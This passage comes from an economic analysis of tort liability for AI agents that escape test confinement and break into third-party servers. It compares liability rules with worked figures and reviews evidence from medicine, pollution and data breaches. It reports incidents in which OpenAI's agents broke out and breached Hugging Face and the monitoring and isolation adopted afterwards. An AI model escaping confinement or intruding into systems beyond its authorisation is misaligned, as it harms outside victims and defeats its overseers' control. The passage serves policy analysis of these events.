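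Now suppose both firms are strictly liable and always split the loss 60/40. The Tenant takes its precaution whatever the Operator does, because spending $20,000 cuts its expected liability by at least $80,000. With the Tenant's precaution in place, the Operator expects to pay $360,000 if it does nothing and $420,000 if it takes its own precaution, so it does nothing. Its precaution would reduce the expected loss by $400,000, but $160,000 of that saving would go to the Tenant. The expected loss and the Tenant's precaution together total $620,000.

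Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, find the same problem with two firms that dump waste in one landfill. If the firms split the clean-up bill in proportion to how much each has dumped, a firm that dumps more also increases the other firm's bill, so both dump too much.

In the invented case, both firms would take their precautions under a different split, with the Operator's share between 75% and 90%. Below 75%, too much of the saving from the Operator's precaution goes to the Tenant. Above 90%, the Tenant's share is too small to justify spending even $20,000. This result depends on each firm having only one precaution to take or leave. Shavell shows that if firms can choose any level of care, no fixed split gives both the right incentive, because each would have to bear the whole loss to have it.

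Juries do not use fixed splits, and a firm that takes more care can expect a smaller share, which gives it a second reason to act. If the Operator's share were 60% when both firms acted but 80% when only the Tenant did, the Operator would face costs of $420,000 by acting and $480,000 by not acting, so it would spend the money.

This second incentive can also be too weak or too strong. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014) shows this with an example of two component makers. Taking care costs each maker 16 and cuts the chance that its component is defective from two-thirds to one-third. If consumers lose 90 only when both components are defective, it is best for only one maker to take care, but neither does. If one defective component is enough to cause the loss, it is best for neither to take care, but both do, because each wants to shift blame to the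 other. The invented case is more like the first version, since the attack needs both a badly confined agent and an open server.

### Negligence

According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998), Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *U.S. v. Carroll Towing* was the first to assign tort liability by explicitly comparing costs and benefits. Under Hand's test, a firm is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. If the other firm has taken its precaution, the Operator's $300,000 precaution prevents $400,000 in expected losses, and the Tenant's $20,000 precaution prevents $200,000. A court that sets the standard correctly therefore requires both.

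Both firms then comply. If the Tenant is careful, a careless Operator has to pay for every attack, an expected $600,000. If the Operator is careful, a careless Tenant expects to pay $400,000. The total falls to $520,000, and the Victim bears the remaining $200,000 in expected losses because neither firm is careless.

Both firms would take care, however the court would divide the damages if both were careless. Landes and Posner (1980) reached this result in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, and Golding (1982) later proved it in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*. If both firms were careless, they would share an expected bill of $1 million. The Operator would prefer to stay careless only if its share were below 30%, and the Tenant only if its share were below 2%. The shares must add up to 100%, so at least one firm would do better by taking care. The other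 would then face the whole bill if it stayed careless, so it would take care too.

The argument depends on a lone careless firm paying for the whole loss. Kornhauser and Revesz show that incentives weaken if the Victim has to absorb the portion attributed to a careful firm. Suppose the Operator's precaution cost $380,000 and prevented $400,000 in losses, so it was worth taking. An Operator liable for only 60% of the total loss would expect to pay $360,000 if it were careless, so it would not take the precaution. Ordinary comparative fault mostly avoids this problem, because a careful firm has no share of the fault.

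To set the standard, the court has to estimate how each precaution changes the chance of an attack. Strict liability for a single defendant would not require this estimate.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, identified another weakness of negligence: it affects how carefully firms do something but not how much of it they do. Careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they still injure, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Suppose running the agent is worth $450,000 a year to the Operator. Under negligence, the Operator spends $300,000 on confinement and makes a profit, even though the total cost, including harm from the remaining attacks, is $520,000. If it also had to pay for that harm, it would not run the agent.

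A mixed rule could address both problems. The Operator would be strictly liable, and could recover part of its payment from the Tenant only if the Tenant was careless. The Tenant would be careful so that it did not have to pay, and the Operator would bear the remaining losses. This resembles strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, with the Tenant in the victim's position.

### Firms too poor to pay

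Negligence works less well on firms with few assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Suppose the Tenant has only $100,000. If the Operator is careful and the Tenant is not, the Tenant has a 4% chance of losing that money, an expected cost of $4,000, so it will not spend $20,000 to avoid the risk. The Operator still takes care, so the total returns to $700,000.

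Under negligence, the Tenant takes the precaution only if it has more than $500,000 to lose, which is exactly the amount it had at stake when the court divided the damages. Under shared strict liability it would need more than $1 million at stake, because the precaution would only halve its chance of having to pay. Shavell therefore considers the problem less serious under negligence. That advantage disappears if courts can tell which attacks a login would have stopped, because a careless Tenant would then pay for only half the attacks and would again need more than $1 million at stake. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that in more realistic models negligence may even produce less care than strict liability.

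One firm's lack of money can also affect another's precautions. Suppose the Tenant has nothing, and the Operator, which is strictly liable, can pay for monitoring that would cut the loss from an attack from $10 million to $8 million. If the Operator has $7 million and is jointly liable, it would lose everything with or without the monitoring, so the monitoring is worth nothing to it. If it owed only a 60% share, the monitoring would cut its bill from $6 million to $4.8 million, which is worth $120,000 a year if the annual chance of an attack is 10%. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. A rich Operator has more reason to monitor under joint liability, where the same monitoring is worth $200,000 a year, so neither rule is always better.

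A poor Tenant is unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid, but a law could require it to. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that compulsory insurance improves care if insurers can see what precautions a firm takes and charge accordingly, but can reduce care if they cannot. An insurer can check from outside whether a server requires a login, but would find it much harder to check how closely an Operator's staff watch an agent overnight. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets would also help, though Shavell warns that it may exclude some firms that ought to be in business.

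### Losses the law does not count

In the standard model, a legal cap on damages has the same effect as a firm's inability to pay, and so does the rule against recovering pure economic loss. Under that rule, the Victim can recover only about $3 million of its $10 million loss in negligence. If the Tenant is careful, a careless Operator expects to pay at most $180,000 a year in damages, so it does not spend $300,000 on confinement. The Tenant still takes care, and the total cost is $620,000. Confinement is worth its cost to the Operator only if it faces more than $5 million in damages.

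If the Tenant also has only $100,000, neither firm spends on safety, because the Tenant expects to lose only $10,000 by being careless and the Operator at most $290,000. The total is $1 million, the same as with no liability.

| Rule | Who acts | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Neither | $1,000,000 |
| Strict liability for the Operator alone | Operator | $700,000 |
| Strict liability split 60/40 | Tenant | $620,000 |
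| Strict liability split 80/20 | Both | $520,000 |
| Negligence with a correct standard | Both | $520,000 |
| Strict liability for the Operator, negligence for the Tenant | Both | $520,000 |
| Negligence, Tenant has only $100,000 | Operator | $700,000 |
| Negligence, only $3 million recoverable | Tenant | $620,000 |
| Negligence, only $3 million recoverable, Tenant has only $100,000 | Neither | $1,000,000 |

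Defences also weaken incentives, and they affect the expensive precaution first. When the full $10 million is recoverable, the Operator stops taking its precaution if it expects a superseding-cause defence to succeed more than half the time. The Tenant's precaution is so cheap that the Tenant would stop only if it expected its defence to succeed more than 95% of the time.

Some limits on liability do no harm. Shavell describes a case in which a tree fell on a speeding bus. The bus was there at that moment only because it was speeding, but speeding does not make a falling tree more likely to hit a bus, so excusing the company from liability does not encourage speeding. Excusing firms for freak accidents is riskier, because whether an accident counts as a freak one depends heavily on how lawyers describe it.

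The Operator would also stop taking precautions if victims could identify it less than half the time. Shavell would increase damages to make up for the cases in which the wrongdoer escapes, so a firm that victims identify half the time would pay double. This argument supports punitive damages more strongly against an Operator that hides evidence of its agent's actions than against one that comes forward.

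Mistakes by courts can make the Operator spend too little or too much. If judges do not realise that better confinement is possible, the Operator will not pay for it. If they demand too much and the Tenant is careful, the Operator will spend up to $500,000 to comply, even if this prevents no more attacks than its $300,000 precaution, because spending only $300,000 would leave it liable for the remaining $200,000 of harm. If compliance would cost more than $500,000, the Operator will take the $300,000 precaution and pay for the attacks that still happen.

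Small random mistakes by courts tend to make firms overcautious, because extra care protects them from a wrong finding, but large ones make care pointless. For example, if courts judged the Tenant correctly but were wrong about the Operator 40% of the time, being careful would cost the Operator $380,000 and being careless $360,000. Golding adds that when firms know more than the court about their own care, letting them claim contribution from each other can produce better results than forbidding it.

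### What current law and the bills would lead firms to do

We can use the same figures to compare the proposals in Congress. We assume the Tenant can pay, and we treat the Developer and the Operator as one firm because they can agree by contract which of them will confine the agent.

Under current negligence law, with $3 million recoverable, only the Tenant acts. The AI LEAD Act would not change this as drafted, because companies cannot sue under it. If Congress let them sue for the full $10 million, the Developer would have a strong reason to confine the agent. But the Victim could collect everything from the Developer, and the Developer could not claim contribution from the Tenant. The Tenant might therefore stop acting. The total would then be $700,000, or $80,000 more than under current law. Adding a right of contribution would probably solve this.

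The AI Agent Accountability Act does better in this example. It would make about $8 million recoverable from a Developer without reasonable safeguards. Carelessness would then cost the Developer $480,000 a year, so the Developer would adopt the safeguards. The Tenant would still face ordinary negligence claims and would take precautions too, which brings the total to $520,000.

If a no-fault fund replaced lawsuits and careless firms never had to repay it, neither firm would have a reason to spend on safety. Immunity for an audited Operator would work only if the auditor required the confinement.

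### Why the firms cannot simply make a deal

When the Operator alone is liable, the Tenant's $20,000 precaution would save the Operator $200,000 a year, so the Operator would pay for it if the two firms knew each other. But before the attack, the Operator doesn't know which server its agent will find. It would have to pay every company that might have left a server open, and paying a thousand of them would cost $20 million a year.

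Having many Tenants also changes what each one's precaution achieves. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose safety depends on everyone's combined effort, on the best effort or on the worst. Confinement resembles the best-effort case, because an agent that cannot get out never reaches any server. Among the Tenants, safety depends on the worst effort, since the agent needs only one open server.

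When safety depends on the firms' combined effort or on the best single effort, the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free ride, even if another firm could do it more cheaply. When safety depends on the worst effort, no firm has a reason to do more than the least careful one, and adding firms with different costs makes the system less reliable. Varian finds that strict liability generally fails in this situation but that negligence can work, partly because the legal standard gives every firm the same level of care to aim for.

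Unlike the Operator, a Host already has a contract with every Tenant, so it can require logins on all its servers at once. If the Operator rents machines from the same Host, the Host can also limit the agent's outgoing traffic. But much of the benefit goes to the Victim, who is not a party to any of these contracts. With no liability, the Operator, the Tenant and the Host would all save money by doing nothing, however easily they could negotiate. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties that have money and can control the firm causing the risk. A Host with a poor Tenant fits that description quite well, although it may respond to liability by turning away useful customers.

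### What the example leaves out

The Tenant may add a login even without liability, because the login also protects its own data. If the Tenant values that protection at more than $20,000 a year, it will add the login under every rule in the table, and the law only needs to influence the Operator. An Operator also has something to lose from an escaped agent, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into the company's own systems.

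The example assumes that the Victim cannot protect itself. If it could, for instance by improving its weekend alerts, it would have less reason to do so when it expected full compensation. Shavell therefore combines strict liability with a defence based on the victim's own carelessness.

It also leaves out legal costs. Strict liability tends to produce more claims, but each negligence claim costs more because the parties argue over whether the firms took enough care. If both firms are careful and every attack leads to a $5 million negligence trial, trials would add an average of $100,000 a year. That would cancel negligence's advantage over the 60/40 split if claims under the split cost nothing to resolve.

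Above all, nobody knows the real chance of an attack. If every chance in the example were halved, the total would be lowest, at $320,000 a year, with only the Tenant acting. A court that still required the Operator to spend $300,000 would raise the total to $420,000.

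## Checking the predictions against evidence

No court has yet made an AI company pay for a break-in by its agent, so nobody can measure how such payments affect spending on safety. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, pollution, medical implants and data breaches. The most useful studies follow a change in the law and compare the people or firms it affected with similar ones it didn't. Comparing firms that face more liability with firms that face less gives weaker evidence, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

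### Several defendants and one loss

In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) used records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001 to study changes in state malpractice rules. Complications of labour and delivery rose where states capped damages for pain and suffering, and fell where they restricted joint and several liability.

The simple model predicts the first result, since doctors with less to lose take less care. The second is more surprising because restricting joint liability also seems to help defendants. But joint liability can leave a hospital paying the doctor's share, so the doctor may have more at stake without it. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found a similar pattern in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, with accidental death rates falling after states reformed the rule.

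These results give some support to several liability in the invented case. A Victim that can collect everything from the Operator may never pursue the Tenant, which could leave the Tenant with little reason to take its precaution, the cheap one. But doctors know that any patient might sue them, and most carry insurance. A small Tenant has never heard of the Victim and may have no assets to lose, so a change in the rule would probably affect it less than it affects doctors.

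*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) suggests that more liability does not always mean more safety. It associates state reforms between 1981 and 2000, most of which limited liability, with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle accidents. One explanation is that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else distinguished the reforming states. Still, the explanation could apply to a contractor such as Irregular, which sells tests that reveal how dangerous a model is. If the contractor had to pay for every mistake, laboratories might buy fewer tests.

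### Polluters with few assets

Pollution is a closer comparison, because its victims are often strangers to the polluter. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling changed the law in some parts of the country more than in others. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that the affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control rather than higher production.

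This is good evidence for the prediction that firms take less care when someone else will bear the loss. It also suggests that a rich laboratory could get around strict rules for Operators by running its riskiest tests through a subsidiary or small contractor that could never pay a large award. The effect on care might be smaller for break-ins than for pollution, since a factory pollutes every day and can adjust gradually, while an Operator may go years without an incident.

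*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a remedy that Texas adopted when it began to require financial guarantees from oil and gas producers, which made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records. A similar requirement for Tenants would be harder to administer, because people don't need a license to put a server online, as drillers do to operate in Texas.

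### Suppliers that stopped selling

The fear that Hosts would turn customers away has a precedent in medical implants. After Vitek's jaw implants failed and the company went bankrupt, patients sued the much richer companies that had supplied its materials. DuPont won most of these cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. According to *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), patenting of implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices. Congress protected most such suppliers in 1998.

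A Host is in much the same position as DuPont, because it earns little from each Tenant and could owe millions over a single one. DuPont's withdrawal suggests that a supplier with a good defence may still leave the market if it has to pay lawyers to prove that defence. Unlike a plastics company, which could not redesign the implant, a Host can require logins by default, which costs it far less than losing the customer.

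The effect also depends on the amount of liability. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that moderately higher liability costs were associated with more research spending by manufacturers, and very high costs with less. They compared industries and did not isolate the effect of a change in law.

### Data breaches

Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. The research on data breaches supports this only in part. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used differences in when states adopted breach-notification laws to estimate their effect. The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

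That is a modest effect, and better security at companies may not explain all of it. A person who hears about a breach can cancel a card, so notification can reduce theft even if the company changes nothing. The laws also require companies to tell people about a breach, which is different from requiring companies to pay them. Companies seldom publish what they spend on security, and most breach suits settle, so it is hard to tell how much negligence claims have added to security.

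### Whether insurers make firms safer

Insurers can improve safety if they can observe risk and charge more for it. Until the mid-1990s, a Michigan state fund paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, regardless of the tanks' condition. When the fund closed to new claims, tank owners had to buy private insurance, which was more expensive for tanks that were likely to leak. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, because owners closed or replaced their worst tanks. This finding is also the best evidence against a no-fault fund for AI agents that charges every company the same levy.

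Cyber insurers have usually known less about what they insure. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined policies filed with American regulators. Some insurers considered a customer's security practices when setting the price, but others relied mainly on the customer's size and industry, or charged a flat rate.

After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to demand specific precautions, such as multi-factor authentication. Insured companies might now be safer because of these precautions, or because insurers turned careless companies away. An agent's confinement is harder to inspect than a login system, which may be one reason some insurers exclude AI risks instead of pricing them.

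### Why a firm might choose not to look

The simple model assumes firms already know the risk, but an AI company has to discover it by testing. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages testing, and punitive damages add to this worry because a test that reveals a danger also shows that the company knew about it.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make this worse. A claimant under strict liability needs to prove little beyond causation, so evidence that the model caused the harm becomes more damaging. Suppose a developer can either offer a model through its own servers, which log each use, or publish it for anyone to download. Victims of a cyberattack will find it much harder to trace the attack to a downloaded copy. The developer therefore gains by choosing the riskier release under either rule, but under negligence a jury might find that choice careless in itself. The same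 reasoning applies to an Operator deciding whether to keep its agents' logs.

Strict liability gives a company less reason to hide its carelessness, because it must pay anyway, though punitive damages would still give it some reason to do so. Negligence gives a company a reason to test, because careful testing is part of its defence. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's lawyers can use this to argue for more testing, and that they could not make that argument under strict liability.

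One reply is to punish concealment. Suppose an agent has broken into the Victim's systems unnoticed, and the Victim could recover $3 million but has only a 5% chance of finding out by itself. If disclosure means paying in full, the Operator expects to pay $150,000 by staying silent and $3 million by speaking up. To make silence equally costly, a court would have to award $60 million whenever it caught a silent Operator, of which $57 million, or 19 times the compensation, would be punitive. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional.

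Legislatures have more room to act. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to look for harmful incidents, disclose them, or employ independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had employed no such evaluators. Another version would penalise a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable company already used. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and give outsiders the power to check.

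A reporting duty avoids the need for enormous awards because it makes failing to report unlawful in itself. California already requires large developers to report some critical safety incidents, but the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. A break-in that costs another company $10 million would probably not qualify.

Protected disclosure instead makes it safer to report. Under an American aviation programme, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. For AI agents, a law could keep a company's incident report out of court, so that the Victim could not use it as an admission, but leave the underlying logs available as evidence.

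Medicine offers some evidence on whether openness is as expensive as companies fear. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began disclosing errors and offering compensation, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, according to *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010). The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall. However, *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that lawsuits against doctors who do not perform surgery became more likely under state laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. One possible reason is that patients learn from an apology about a mistake they had not noticed.

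Anthropic took that risk in July when it searched its old test runs for break-ins. The first victims it contacted had not noticed the break-ins, so a company that cared only about lawsuits would have had good reason not to look. This is only weak evidence against the bleakest version of Ramakrishnan's argument, because OpenAI's announcement had made it more likely that someone would ask Anthropic the same question, and a laboratory that searched and kept quiet would not appear in the public record.

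OpenAI's reports show how a company's candour can help claimants. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reported that OpenAI's technical report conceded that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. On the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that they "should have". The second wording would be much more useful to a claimant. The usual rule against using later precautions to prove negligence may not help OpenAI, because many courts do not apply it to a company's own analysis of what went wrong.

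OpenAI has nevertheless continued to create such records, including a public page of incidents, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run of this kind. The company has also given four outside groups access under terms that, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, cover publication and disclosure periods. Outside assessors partly answer Ramakrishnan, since a company finds it harder to ignore a danger that someone else has written down. But these arrangements are voluntary, and OpenAI could end them.

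### What the firms changed after July

On 21 July, OpenAI announced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of training on models meant for release, was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and was rewriting its main safety framework. By late October, OpenAI was describing in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how frontier training would resume with stronger defences. The monitoring has lasted longer than the pause. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November it covered most uses of OpenAI's models, including all internal uses involving tools.

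Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then restarted them with stronger isolation and a monitor that can stop a run in progress. It asked every outside organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices, including checking the test network before each evaluation. If courts come to treat those practices as ordinary care, careless contractors will also be easier to sue.

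The other firms announced less. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* promised a white paper on standards for internet access during tests. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the agents had used and tightened the controls on its servers. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* announced no change to Modal's service. It advised customers to require a login on anything public and to limit outgoing traffic. It also pointed out that access without a login is never the default.

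### Which motive explains the changes

Liability law isn't needed to explain Hugging Face's changes, because the company suffered the loss itself. Modal's response matches the model's prediction for a Host that does not expect to pay, but it is also consistent with a company sincerely believing that its platform worked.

The two laboratories' actions are harder to interpret. Axios reports that OpenAI said its measures were not only a reaction to the breach. OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability, which was a separate reason to tighten security. Better containment also protected OpenAI's own systems.

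OpenAI introduced its first controls before the attorneys general wrote on 3 August and more than two months before the first lawsuit. The controls were therefore not a response to an actual suit or subpoena, although the company's lawyers could have expected both. From August onwards, regulators, claimants and worried customers were all putting pressure on OpenAI, and no public evidence shows how much each mattered.

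The areas the laboratories had protected before July may be more informative. Anthropic began a company-wide security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It was concerned about well-resourced attackers and its own growing use of agents, among other things. Anthropic says the drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI was already monitoring its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

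Both companies had therefore left a gap where much of the harm could fall on outsiders. The model predicts this for firms that do not expect to pay for strangers' losses. An oversight would also explain the gap, since both companies seem to have assumed that nothing real could happen in a test environment.

Besides liability, reputation is the main motive for companies to prevent harm. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the bad publicity from a lawsuit deters companies more than the damages do. But the effect seems to depend on who the victims are. Karpoff and Lott found in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993) that lost reputation made up most of the cost of corporate fraud, whose victims are often customers or investors who can take their money elsewhere. With Wehrly, they later found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*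 (2005) that polluters lost about as much market value as their legal penalties cost, so reputation added little. A stranger hacked by an AI agent, like a polluter's neighbour, is not the company's customer. OpenAI's customers may still worry that its agents will break into their systems next, so reputation probably matters more to OpenAI than to a chemical plant.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for regulation, urging governments to require developers, model hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. That would spread the duty well beyond the laboratories, which suits OpenAI, but it is also close to the allocation that the two-precaution example supports. The list does not clearly include a Tenant that neither runs nor uses an AI model.

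Researchers may not be able to tell from future changes in state law how much liability matters to the laboratories. A laboratory is unlikely to confine its agents differently for victims in Ohio and Texas, so researchers would have no unaffected group to compare. Tenants would be easier to study because anyone can scan the internet for servers that require no login. If one state made Tenants liable for attacks launched from such servers, researchers could count the open servers run by companies there and elsewhere, before and after the law took effect.
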